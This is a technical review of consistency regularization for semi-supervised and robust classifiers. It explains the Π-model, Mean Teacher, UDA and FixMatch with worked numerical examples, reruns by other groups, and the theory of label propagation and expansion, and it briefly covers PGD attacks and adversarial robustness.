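# Consistency regularization on clean inputs: UDA, AugMix and related methods, and the case of attacked inputs

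## What a consistency penalty is

Consistency regularization trains machine-learning models, mostly classifiers, so that their predictions change little when an input changes in a way that should not matter. For example, shifting a photograph of a cat by two pixels or rewording a positive film review should not change the model's prediction. The training procedure makes two or more versions of one input, runs the model on each, and adds a penalty that grows as the predictions diverge. The penalty needs no label, so it suits semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers have also used it to make models more robust to noise, blur and compression, and to inputs altered by an adversary. The reasons for using it in semi-supervised learning and against noise, blur and compression do not obviously apply to adversarial inputs.

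### The objective

A classifier is a function f with adjustable weights that takes an input x and outputs one probability for each of C classes. An augmentation T is a random transformation meant to keep the label, such as a crop, a small rotation or a paraphrase, and each draw of T produces one view of the input. Training with a consistency penalty minimizes

supervised loss + λ · D( f(T₁(x)), f(T₂(x)) )

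The supervised loss is usually the cross-entropy between the prediction and the true label, averaged over the labelled inputs. D measures how far apart the two predictions are, averaged over all inputs, labelled or not. The weight λ sets how much D counts relative to the supervised loss.

In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) formally require every augmented example to have the same true label as the original. Which transformations meet this condition depends on the task. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) flipped photographs of animals and vehicles left to right but did not flip house numbers.

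Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the cluster assumption to explain why agreement between views should improve a classifier. The assumption is that inputs of the same class form dense clumps separated by sparse regions. A decision boundary that cuts through a clump separates many views from their near neighbours and so incurs a large penalty. Training therefore pushes the boundary into the sparse regions. If the assumption doesn't hold for the data, unlabelled examples can make the classifier worse.

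### Four ways to measure disagreement

Take a three-class problem and two views of one image. On one view the model outputs p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), on the other q = (0.50, 0.10, 0.40). Both put the first class on top, so accuracy would register no difference between them. The usual choices of D all do, though by different amounts (natural logarithms throughout):

| Measure | Formula | Value for p and q | Value when both predictions equal p |
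|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² | 0.305 | 0 |
| KL divergence from p to q | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) | 0.451 | 0 |
| KL divergence from q to p | Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) | 0.927 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, p as target | −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ | 0.826 | 0.375 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m the mean of p and q | 0.135 | 0 |

KL divergence is asymmetric. The third class gets 0.40 in one prediction and 0.02 in the other, a ratio of 20, and the formula weights the logarithm of that ratio by 0.40 in one direction and by 0.02 in the other. KL also has no upper bound. If the 0.02 is lowered to 0.0001 and the difference is added to the first class, the KL divergence from q to p rises from 0.93 to 3.04, while the squared difference rises only from 0.305 to 0.337 and JS from 0.135 to 0.170. JS between two predictions cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693.

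Cross-entropy is the only one of these penalties that does not fall to zero when the predictions agree. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, write it as the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first prediction. The 0.375 in the table is that entropy. Because entropy is low when a prediction is confident, a cross-entropy penalty can reward confidence as well as agreement, depending on how training treats the target.

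Researchers have chosen among these measures more by trial than by theory. Laine and Aila got slightly but consistently better results with squared difference than with cross-entropy. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, tested a range of penalties from squared difference to KL and found that squared difference worked best on a digit-recognition task with 250 labels. They suggest this is because networks are overconfident and squared difference discounts the target's confidence, but they ran no experiment to test this explanation. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used KL.

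### Fixed targets, and why agreement alone is worthless

Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The gradient can flow through both predictions in the penalty, so that each moves towards the other, or the procedure can treat one prediction as a fixed target, so that only the other moves. A fixed target makes sense when there is some reason to trust one prediction more, for instance because it comes from a less distorted view. The entropy of a fixed target is constant, so the cross-entropy penalty then has exactly the same gradient as the KL penalty. The extra entropy term in cross-entropy pushes the target towards confidence only when the gradient also flows through the target.

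Both arrangements have a more basic problem, which is that a model can bring the penalty to zero without learning anything. Suppose a model outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for every input. Its predictions on any two views are identical, so the squared difference, KL and JS are all zero, and so is the gradient.

Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, recognized that their penalty allowed such trivial solutions. They added a second term, which they call mutual exclusivity, that pushes each prediction towards probability one for a single class and zero for the rest. This rules out vague predictions, but a model that predicts "cat" with certainty for every input still minimizes both terms. The supervised loss rules out that model, because it gets most of the labelled examples wrong. The labels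 tie the predictions to the correct classes, and the penalty extends the prediction at each input to its neighbourhood.

Even with labels, training can fail if the consistency penalty is weighted too heavily. Laine and Aila found that λ had to start at zero and rise slowly, or the network easily got stuck in what they call a "degenerate solution" with no meaningful classification. Tarvainen and Valpola describe a milder version as confirmation bias. The model produces its own targets, some of which are wrong, and if disagreement is penalized too heavily relative to misclassification, the model keeps reproducing its errors.

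### The Π-model

Laine and Aila's Π-model (pronounced "pi") is about the simplest working instance. For each batch of images, training does the following:

1. Draw a random augmentation of every image and run the network on it.
2. Draw a second augmentation of the same images and run the network again. Dropout, which switches off random units inside the network, differs between the two runs as well.
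3. Compute the cross-entropy against the true label for whichever images have one.
4. Compute the squared difference between the two predictions for all images.
5. Add the two, with the weight on the second term rising from zero over the first 80 of 300 passes through the data, and update the weights. The gradient flows through both predictions.

The augmentations were mild by later standards: shifts of up to two pixels, horizontal flips where the task allowed them, and a little Gaussian noise. Sajjadi and colleagues had published the same idea a few months earlier. They ran each image through the network four or five times and summed the squared differences between every pair of outputs, so the Π-model is their penalty with two passes.

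CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Using labels for 4,000 of its 50,000 training images, Laine and Aila reported a test error of 34.85% with labels alone and 12.36% with a consistency penalty. Sajjadi and colleagues used stronger augmentation and a different network, and their two penalty terms together reduced the error from 13.60% to 11.29%. Tarvainen and Valpola rebuilt the Π-model on a network similar to Laine and Aila's and got 13.20%, against 20.66% for a labels-only baseline that they stopped early to limit overfitting. The three results with a penalty lie within two percentage points of each other, while the three baselines span 21 points. The penalty helped in every case, but the size of the reported gain depends largely on how carefully the comparison was made.

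With all 50,000 labels, the benefit almost disappears. Error fell from 6.05% to 5.56% in Laine and Aila's experiments, but rose from 5.82% to 6.06% in Tarvainen and Valpola's rerun, a difference about as large as the spread between runs.

### Other sources of noise, other sources of the target

Three more methods from the same period keep the structure of the objective, and each changes one part of it. Their scores are outdated and useful mainly for showing how much each change helped.

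Bachman and colleagues put the noise in the model. They perturb one "parent" model at random, for example with dropout, and call the resulting collection of "child" models a pseudo-ensemble. Their penalty discourages differences between the child models' outputs, and optionally between their hidden layers too. Noise on the input is a special case, since the input can be treated as the network's first layer. On the MNIST handwritten digits with 100 labels, a network trained with dropout and Gaussian noise but no penalty had an error rate of 22.89%, and adding the penalty on unlabelled digits reduced it to 10.79%. With 600 labels, the penalty reduced the error rate from 7.59% to 2.44%.

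In a second experiment, with all labels available, they computed the classification loss only on the unperturbed parent network and applied dropout only through the agreement penalty. The error was 1.08%, against 1.05% for ordinary dropout. Dropout therefore seems to have helped this network mostly by making its predictions stable under the noise.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, had a different purpose. They had plenty of labels and wanted a network that gives the same output for an image and for a compressed or resized copy of it. Their method pairs the original image with a copy carrying random Gaussian noise, applies the task loss to the original only, and penalizes the difference between the two outputs. They kept the noisy copies away from the task loss because the obvious alternative, training on them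 as extra labelled examples, made the model underfit: on an image-ranking task the score dropped from 7,312 to 5,065 at the stronger noise level. (They call their classification penalty a KL divergence, but the formula they print is cross-entropy, entropy term included.)

On ImageNet, stability training barely changed top-1 accuracy on the original images (77.9% with it and 77.8% without), but raised accuracy on heavily compressed JPEG copies from 61.1% to 67.9%. The training noise was Gaussian, so some robustness carried over to a different kind of distortion. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) later compared the method with plain data augmentation and also reported better robustness to distortion types and strengths absent from training.

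Mean Teacher, the method of Tarvainen and Valpola, changes the source of the target. In the Π-model both predictions come from the same weights, so the target is no better than the prediction it corrects. Laine and Aila had already tried one remedy, temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the past predictions for each training image and uses that as the target. But each average updates only once per pass through the data, which is slow on a large dataset. Tarvainen and Valpola average the weights instead. Alongside the network in training (the student) they keep a second copy (the teacher) whose weights follow

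teacher weights ← α · teacher weights + (1 − α) · student weights

after every step, with α at 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later in most of their runs. The teacher's prediction is a fixed target, and no gradient flows into it.

Mean Teacher's better target helped most when labels were scarcest. With 250 labels on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the error was 27.77% for training on labels alone, 9.69% for Tarvainen and Valpola's version of the Π-model and 4.35% for Mean Teacher. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the errors were 13.20% for the Π-model and 12.31% for Mean Teacher, and with every label in use the two penalties behaved almost identically. Mean Teacher still needed noise, and performed poorly when Tarvainen and Valpola removed both input augmentation and dropout.

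### Three goals that share one penalty

These methods serve different purposes, and a good score on one is weak evidence about another.

Generalizing from few labels means low error on ordinary test images after training on a small labelled set. The Π-model and Mean Teacher scores measure this. Corruption robustness means accuracy on inputs damaged by noise, blur, weather or compression that is not aimed at the model. Adversarial robustness means accuracy on the worst perturbation an attacker can find within a stated size limit. Bachman and colleagues mention an old distinction from optimization that fits the last two well. Stochastic programming looks for a solution that does well on average over a known distribution of disturbances, while robust optimization looks for one with the best worst case over a set of them. A model can do well on average even if some small change to nearly every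 input would make it fail.

The goals are easy to confuse. Zheng and colleagues begin by citing adversarial examples as evidence that networks are unstable, then train on random noise and test on compressed images. Their method, stability training, improved results on compressed images by nearly seven points but brought no measurable gain on clean ones, which shows that progress on one goal may not bring progress on another.

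The standard tests of corruption robustness are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) describes how each applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the ordinary test set, producing 75 damaged versions of every image. The model must not have trained on any of the 15 types. The CIFAR-10-C score is the error averaged over types and severities. ImageNet-C adds up the model's error over the five severities for each corruption type, then divides it by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average of these ratios over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. An mCE of 100% means that the model does as badly as AlexNet on average. Because mCE is not a proportion of wrong answers, it can't be compared with the CIFAR-10-C score.

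Measuring adversarial robustness requires an attack. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input to raise the model's loss, under a limit such as "no colour value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255". Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for δ by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, taking a small step that raises the loss, pulling the result back inside the limit, and repeating; PGD-100 does this 100 times. Adversarial training runs a shorter search against the current weights at every training step and trains on the perturbed inputs. The accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed, and some defences make the gradient uninformative without making the model robust. AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, guards against this. One of its attacks uses no gradients,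 and an input counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured how adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case perturbations, affects average-case robustness. Averaged over four network architectures, it lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 27.2%, and on the 100-class version, CIFAR-100-C, from 55.6% to 55.2%. For one architecture, a Wide ResNet, it raised the CIFAR-100-C error from 53.3% to 55.1%. These results suggest that adversarial training helps very little against corruptions such as weather and blur.

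### Which views get compared

The most useful way to distinguish the methods is by which two views the penalty compares. A view is "clean" here if no adversary has altered it, so a photograph ruined by JPEG compression still counts as clean. An image with a perturbation aimed at the model counts as attacked, even if the perturbation is invisible.

Everything described so far pairs one clean view of an input with another, using the penalty D( f(T₁(x)), f(T₂(x)) ). Both views are drawn at random, without regard to the model's weaknesses.

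A penalty that compares a clean input with an attacked one has the form D( f(x), f(x + δ) ), where the training procedure searches for δ against the current weights. Virtual adversarial training is an example. Tarvainen and Valpola describe it as similar to the Π-model, but with an adversarial perturbation instead of independent noise. The clean prediction can still serve as the reference for the attacked one.

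When both inputs are attacked, the penalty is D( f(T₁(x) + δ₁), f(T₂(x) + δ₂) ). The procedure augments the input twice, attacks each view separately, and penalizes differences between the two predictions.

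## Unsupervised Data Augmentation: consistency on unlabelled data

The Π-model and Mean Teacher created their views of each input with small shifts, flips and slight noise. By 2019 supervised learning had much stronger augmentations, but practitioners applied them only to labelled examples, and a small labelled set limits how much any augmentation can help. Xie and colleagues used these strong augmentations in the existing consistency penalty, which applies to every unlabelled example. They called the method Unsupervised Data Augmentation (UDA), posted it as a preprint in 2019 and presented it at NeurIPS in 2020. They claimed that the quality of the augmentation largely determines how well such a penalty works.

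### The objective

Each training step draws a batch of labelled inputs and a larger batch of unlabelled ones. For a labelled input x₁ with true class y and an unlabelled input x₂, UDA minimizes the average of

−ln f_y(x₁) + λ · CE( f̃(x₂), f(T(x₂)) )

The first term is the supervised loss. The second is a cross-entropy penalty. Its fixed target is the prediction of f̃ on x₂, where f̃ is a frozen copy of the current model. Xie and colleagues set λ to 1 in most experiments and to 20 for ImageNet with 10% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, each training step used 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.

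For images, UDA computes the target from a lightly augmented copy of each unlabelled image. It crops and flips unlabelled images just as it does labelled ones, so that the model predicts the target on the same kind of input it learned from. UDA applies the strong augmentation only to the second view.

### RandAugment, back-translation and word replacement

For images, UDA uses RandAugment, which picks image transformations at random. An older method, AutoAugment, searches for a good combination of transformations, which requires labelled data. UDA's version of RandAugment draws two operations per image from a list of 15, which includes rotation, shearing, colour inversion, contrast changes and Cutout (blanking out a square patch). The strength of each operation is also random.

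For text, the main augmentation is back-translation, in which one model translates an English text into French and another translates it back. This usually yields a paraphrase. How much the paraphrase differs depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the translation model picks a less likely word. At temperature 0 the paraphrases of a text are all identical, and at 1 they are diverse but barely readable. Xie and colleagues got the best results between 0.7 and 0.9.

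Back-translation gives little control over which words survive, and in topic classification a few keywords carry most of the information. For DBPedia, a topic-classification dataset, UDA therefore replaces individual words according to their TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the whole collection. If C is the highest score in the text and Z is the average of C minus each word's score, a word with score s gets replaced with probability

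min( 0.7 · (C − s) / Z, 1 )

In a four-word text with scores 0, 1, 2 and 5, the replacement probabilities are 1, 0.93, 0.70 and 0. The keyword always stays and most of the filler changes. The replacements come from the whole vocabulary, with a preference for uninformative words, so the new text may not be grammatical.

### Masking, sharpening and annealing

To reduce the risk of confirmation bias, UDA applies the consistency penalty only to unlabelled examples for which the model's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.5 on ImageNet.

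UDA also sharpens the targets that remain. A classifier turns raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and dividing the scores by a temperature τ below 1 first makes the result more confident. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. With UDA's τ of 0.4, the prediction (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes about (0.998, 0.002, 0.0001), so the prediction on the augmented view has to reach 0.998 instead of 0.90 before the gradient vanishes. Without sharpening, a fixed target would not push the model to become more confident in this way. The mask removes the prediction (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), so it is not used as a target.

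A large network can memorize the labelled examples long before it has learned much from the unlabelled ones. A third technique, training signal annealing, counters this by leaving a labelled example out of the loss if the model already gives its true class a probability above a threshold, which rises during training from chance level to 1. On the slowest schedule, with five classes, the threshold is only about 0.27 halfway through training.

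Xie and colleagues tested training signal annealing (TSA) on Yelp-5, a set of reviews rated one to five stars, using 2,500 labels and a network with random initial weights. The error was 41.35% with the slowest schedule and 49.06% with the fastest. It was 50.81% for a "baseline without TSA" and 50.80% for training on the labels alone. If that baseline included the consistency penalty, as the wording suggests, the penalty did not reduce the error on this task until annealing held back labelled examples.

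### Results with few labels

The central experiment changes only the augmentation. All the CIFAR-10 figures come from a small Wide ResNet with 1.5 million weights:

| Augmentation | Error with all 50,000 labels, supervised | Error with 4,000 labels, UDA |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 5.36% | 10.94% |
| Cutout | 4.42% | 5.43% |
| RandAugment | 4.23% | 4.32% |

With crop and flip alone, UDA's error is only a little lower than the roughly 12% that the Π-model and Mean Teacher reached on other networks, which supports the view that most of UDA's improvement comes from the augmentation. Cutout alone accounts for 5.5 of the 6.6 points between the top and bottom rows. Xie and colleagues also found that the error fell gradually as they let RandAugment use more kinds of transformation.

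"Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training" concludes that an augmentation's value in supervised learning predicts its value in consistency training. The three augmentations rank in the same order in both settings, and on Yelp-5 back-translation beat random word swaps, which beat no augmentation, in both. However, the conclusion is based on only three data points per dataset.

UDA's best-known result is an error of 4.20% on IMDb, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with 20 labels. The best earlier model that did not use BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, had 4.32% with 25,000 labels. The pretraining deserves much of the credit for the 4.20%, as the results for different starting points show:

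| Starting weights | IMDb, 20 labels: without UDA | with UDA | Yelp-5, 2,500 labels: without UDA | with UDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27% | 25.23% | 50.80% | 41.35% |
| BERT, smaller version | 18.40% | 5.45% | 41.00% | 33.80% |
| BERT, larger version | 11.72% | 4.78% | 38.90% | 33.54% |
| Larger BERT, further trained on unlabelled reviews | 6.50% | 4.20% | 32.39% | 32.08% |

A model trained with UDA from random weights, using 20 labels, still misclassifies a quarter of IMDb reviews. UDA gains less from the unlabelled reviews if BERT has already trained on them. In that case, it removes about a third of the remaining errors on IMDb and almost none on Yelp-5, where the larger BERT trained with all 650,000 labels has an error rate of 29.32%.

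On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, UDA raised top-1 accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78%. The 58.84% model also used RandAugment on its labelled images (without it, accuracy was 55.09%), so the ten-point gain comes from the unlabelled images and the consistency penalty on them. With all ImageNet labels and 1.3 million extra images from a different collection, accuracy rose only from 78.43% to 79.05%.

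All of these figures are for ordinary test inputs. Xie and colleagues measured UDA's accuracy with few labels but did not test it against attacks, so their results don't show how a UDA model would perform under PGD. They did compare UDA, on ordinary test images, with virtual adversarial training, which picks the small perturbation that most changes the model's prediction. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, the error was 5.43% for UDA and 36.03% for virtual adversarial training. They attribute the gap to artificial high-frequency patterns in adversarial noise that real images lack, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

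### Reruns by other groups

Published error rates for semi-supervised methods often come from different code, and Ouali and colleagues list a shared implementation as one condition for a realistic comparison. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) reimplemented UDA in *FixMatch*, alongside their own simpler method and several others. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, UDA's error was 4.88%, close to the 4.32% that Xie and colleagues originally reported. With 250 labels it was 8.82% instead of the original 5.43%, and with 40 labels, which Xie and colleagues had not tried, it was 29.05%. On SVHN with 40 labels, the average error was 52.63%, with a spread of 20 points between labelled sets. Sohn and colleagues warn that the same technique can score differently in different implementations, even with the same network, because details such as the optimizer and weight decay matter so much.

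They also found, in experiments on their own method, that sharpening made no significant difference once a confidence threshold was in place. Setting that threshold low reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *USB*, ran UDA on 15 tasks in vision, text and audio, most of them with two sizes of labelled set, and started every model from pretrained weights. UDA beat training on labels alone in 25 of the 28 settings. On IMDb with 20 labels it reduced the error from 20.63% to 9.36%, still well short of the 5.45% that Xie and colleagues reported for the smaller BERT. The three failures were all text tasks with the smaller labelled set. The error rose from 15.01% to 18.73% on news topics (AG News, 40 labels), from 51.74% to 52.48% on Amazon reviews (250 labels), and from 50.27% to 58.22% on Yelp reviews (250 labels). With four or five times as many labels,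 UDA helped on all three. The penalty is therefore least reliable when labels are scarcest, which is when users need it most. A likely reason is that a model trained on too few labels produces wrong targets with enough confidence to pass the threshold.

### Random words and no extra unlabelled text

Xie and colleagues attribute UDA's success on text partly to paraphrases that vary the wording but keep the meaning. Lowell, Lipton and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* by replacing back-translation with a much cruder augmentation, which replaces each word with probability 0.3 by a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The resulting text is often nonsense, and sometimes it loses the word that made a review positive.

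The experiments used ten labelled examples per class and four classification tasks. On IMDb, Yelp and Amazon reviews, random replacement did as well as back-translation or better. The fourth task was to decide from sentences in a medical article whether a treatment had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. On this task, back-translation lowered F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) by 7.5 points compared with training on the labels alone, while random replacement raised it by 6. The translation models had not been trained on scientific text, which probably explains why back-translation failed.

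Lowell and colleagues then dropped the unlabelled data and applied the consistency penalty only to the labelled examples. Except with back-translation on the medical task, this produced between 20% of the full gain (Yelp with back-translation) and 48% (Amazon with random replacement, where the labelled set had 20 reviews out of 3.6 million). On IMDb, the share rose from 22% to 74% when BERT was first trained on the unlabelled reviews in the ordinary way. Part of UDA's gain on text therefore comes from ordinary regularization, not from spreading labels to new examples.

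Adding the unlabelled Amazon reviews raised accuracy and also made it depend much less on which 20 reviews had labels. Without the consistency penalty, accuracy varied by 17.8 points across different choices of labelled reviews, and applying the penalty to labelled data alone widened the range to 21.4 points.

Lowell and colleagues extended UDA's consistency penalty to labelling individual words, such as the names of people in a news article, and it helped on two of three datasets. On the third, EBM-NLP, where the model marks the patients, treatments and outcomes in medical abstracts, UDA with unlabelled data lowered F1 by 6.3 points with random word replacement and by 3.4 points when BERT proposed the new words. Lay workers had labelled the training abstracts, while doctors had labelled the test abstracts. Lowell and colleagues suspect that the penalty amplified the lay workers' habit of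 marking too many words.

### Label propagation on a graph

Xie and colleagues offer a theory of why unlabelled examples help. Treat every possible input as a node in a graph, and draw an edge between two nodes if the augmentation can turn one into the other. The graph then splits into components, groups of nodes that chains of edges connect with each other but not with anything outside. The theory makes three assumptions:

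- Augmentation never changes the true label.
- Every augmented input is one that could also occur in the unlabelled data.
- Augmentation is reversible: if it can turn x into x′, it can also turn x′ into x.

Under the first assumption, all nodes in a component have the same true label, so one labelled example determines the label of every node in it. For example, a label on "a superb film" extends to "an excellent movie" through one paraphrase and to "excellent, this movie" through a second, even if no single back-translation leads from the first phrase to the last. Supervised augmentation extends a label only to the direct neighbours of the labelled example. In Xie and colleagues' illustration with 15 nodes, supervised training determines the labels of 7 nodes with simple augmentation and 9 with advanced augmentation, while UDA determines 10 with simple augmentation and all 15 with advanced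 augmentation.

The theorem gives the probability that a new test input lands in a component without any labelled example. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a random input falls in component i, and suppose there are m labelled examples, drawn independently. The test input falls in component i with probability Pᵢ, and all m labelled examples miss that component with probability (1 − Pᵢ)^m. Summing over components gives

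probability that the label cannot be inferred = Σ Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)^m

Suppose there are three components with masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and four labelled examples. The three terms are 0.5 · 0.5⁴ = 0.031, 0.3 · 0.7⁴ = 0.072 and 0.2 · 0.8⁴ = 0.082, which add up to about 18.5%. Now suppose the second and third components belong to the same class and a better augmentation connects them. Two components of mass 0.5 remain, and the sum drops to 2 · 0.5 · 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. The old augmentation would need eight labelled examples to do as well.

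The theorem also states that with k components, a number of labels proportional to k/ε is enough to reduce the probability to about ε. The published proof is wrong to claim that components of equal mass are the worst case. With ten labels, masses of 0.1 and 0.9 give a sum of about 3.5%, whereas two equal components give 0.1%. The conclusion still holds, because P(1 − P)^m is at most 1/(e·m), where e is about 2.718, so the sum is at most k/(e·m). With ten components, 74 labels are enough to bring the probability below 5%, whatever the masses.

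### Where the assumptions fail

Real augmentations violate all three assumptions to some degree. Cutout is not reversible, because it discards part of the image and no operation in RandAugment can restore it. Sohn and colleagues note that heavily augmented images almost certainly lie outside the data distribution, and that earlier research had found this to be an advantage. Lowell and colleagues replace words at random, which produces texts that no reviewer would write.

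Label preservation matters most in the theory, where a single edge between two classes merges their components, even if the augmentation rarely produces it. Training tolerates occasional label changes. If one paraphrase in a hundred turns a positive review negative, the other 99 still push the prediction in the right direction. This is probably why random replacement works at all, and why Xie and colleagues got their best results with a translation temperature that sacrifices some accuracy for variety.

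The theory also assumes that training spreads labels perfectly along every chain, and UDA's own results contradict this. The graph contains all possible inputs, so its components don't depend on how many unlabelled examples are in the training set. Yet with 250 CIFAR-10 labels and RandAugment, the error was 5.43% with 50,000 unlabelled images, 11.01% with 20,000 and 35.41% with 5,000. Reducing the number of labels had a far smaller effect. Going from 4,000 to 250 with all the unlabelled images available raised the error by only about one point. If RandAugment connected each class into a single component, four labels per class would also be enough to classify every image correctly, but in the rerun by Sohn and colleagues, UDA misclassified 29% of test images with four labels per class.

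A NeurIPS reviewer of the UDA paper objected that the same argument would support older methods such as nearest neighbours, and that it does not explain why advanced augmentation should do better than simple augmentation. The theory does address the second point, because more varied augmentation creates more edges and hence fewer components. But Xie and colleagues did not count components or edges for any real dataset, so the graph only illustrates how UDA might work.

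### Expansion in place of perfect propagation

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory that allows for wrong labels and occasional bad augmentations. A classifier that has learned from the labelled data, and makes some mistakes, assigns a provisional label, or pseudolabel, to every input. A second model then learns to match the pseudolabels while keeping its predictions consistent under augmentation. The theory addresses when the second model is more accurate than the first.

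Two inputs count as neighbours if their augmented versions overlap, allowing for a small distance r. The augmentations don't need to be reversible, because two photographs can be neighbours if augmentation can turn both into the same damaged image. The result depends on two properties of the data.

Expansion means that small groups of inputs have many neighbours. Precisely, a class has (a, c)-expansion if every set containing at most a fraction a of the class has a neighbourhood within the class that is at least c times as large as the set or covers the whole class. Separation means that augmentation seldom crosses between classes. It requires that at most a fraction μ of inputs have an augmented version that is in another class or within r of a point in another class.

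Now take a cluster of inputs with wrong pseudolabels. By expansion, the cluster has a larger set of neighbours with correct ones. A model that keeps the wrong labels and stays consistent must also mislabel those neighbours, and so disagree with more pseudolabels than it would by correcting the cluster. The cheaper solution is to overrule the mistakes. If the first classifier gets less than a third of every class wrong, and the expansion factor is above 3 for sets up to the size of its errors in its worst class, then

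error of second model ≤ 2/(c − 1) · error of first model + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

where c is the expansion factor or one over the worst class's error rate, whichever is smaller. Wei and colleagues show that certain bell-shaped clusters of data have an expansion factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. If the first classifier gets 10% of each class wrong, the bound is 4% plus 2.4μ. At c = 3 the first factor equals 1 and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

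The bound also accounts for the trade-off that Xie and colleagues found by tuning. Stronger augmentation enlarges the neighbourhoods, which raises c, but it can also move more inputs into another class, which raises μ. The graph-based theory includes only the first effect.

Expansion has to hold for the whole population of possible inputs. Wei and colleagues do not expect it to hold in a training set, where the examples are too far apart to be neighbours. They illustrated this with BigGAN, an image generator whose possible outputs they could search. Typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours close by, but the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. A method that passed labels only between training images would therefore be unable to spread them. A neural network can avoid this problem because it generalizes between examples, and Wei and colleagues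 prove that the number of unlabelled examples it needs grows only polynomially if it separates the classes by a wide enough margin. Unlike the graph theory, this result accounts for the amount of unlabelled data, but its bounds do not predict the error rates in UDA's experiments.

The consistency term in Wei and colleagues' theory is stricter than UDA's. It counts an input as a failure if any point in its allowed set changes the prediction, including points within r of an augmented version. UDA penalizes inconsistency only on the augmentations it draws, so a low UDA penalty does not ensure that the theorem gives a useful guarantee. Wei and colleagues describe their term as consistency with respect to adversarial examples, but they use it to bound the error on ordinary inputs, not the error under attack.

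## FixMatch: turning the clean prediction into a label

FixMatch, by Sohn and colleagues, replaces UDA's sharpened target with a plain class label. If the model predicts "cat" with high confidence for a lightly augmented image, FixMatch trains it on a heavily distorted version of that image as though a person had labelled it "cat". FixMatch also drops UDA's training signal annealing, leaving very few settings to tune.

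### The loss, and two images

Write w for the weak augmentation and S for the strong one. For a labelled image x₁ with true class y and an unlabelled image x₂, FixMatch minimizes the average of

−ln f_y(w(x₁)) + λ · [ max f(w(x₂)) ≥ τ ] · ( −ln f_ŷ(S(x₂)) )

Here ŷ is the class with the highest probability in f(w(x₂)). The square bracket equals 1 if that probability reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Sohn and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and λ to 1 on every dataset except ImageNet. The weak augmentation shifts the image by up to 12.5% and, except on images of house numbers, flips it half the time. The strong augmentation is either RandAugment or CTAugment, followed by Cutout. CTAugment adjusts the strength of its distortions during training, based on how well the model classifies distorted labelled images.

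Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the model outputs (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) on the weak view of an image. The top probability exceeds the 0.95 threshold, so the pseudolabel is "cat". If the model outputs (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) on the strong view, the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. The gradient raises the score for cat and lowers the other two, ship three times as strongly as dog. It still raises the cat score after the probability of cat on the strong view reaches 0.97, because the target is 1. No gradient flows through the pseudolabel.

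For a second image, the model predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on the weak view. "Cat" is probably right, and UDA's lower threshold would accept this prediction. FixMatch multiplies the image's loss by zero, so the image has no effect on this training step. It comes back in later batches with new augmentations, and contributes to the loss once the model's top probability on its weak view reaches 0.95.

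Few images pass the threshold early in training, so the second term starts small without a schedule. Sohn and colleagues suggest this is why they could keep λ constant, whereas Laine and Aila had to raise it from zero.

### Why the weak view sets the label

As in UDA, the weak view resembles the labelled images, while strong augmentation removes or distorts some of the evidence. When the two predictions disagree, the one on the weak view is more likely to be right, so moving the other towards it improves the model on average. When both views are attacked, neither provides a prediction reliable enough to use as the target for the other.

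Sohn and colleagues changed the augmentations one at a time, using 250 CIFAR-10 labels. With strong augmentation on both views, training diverged early. With weak augmentation on both, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. This is probably because a model that already labels one weak view with 0.97 confidence can learn almost nothing from another weak view except to be more confident. With no augmentation on the view that sets the label, the model overfitted its own guesses. No run used a strong view to label a weak one, but that setup is unlikely to work, given that training diverged when both views were strong.

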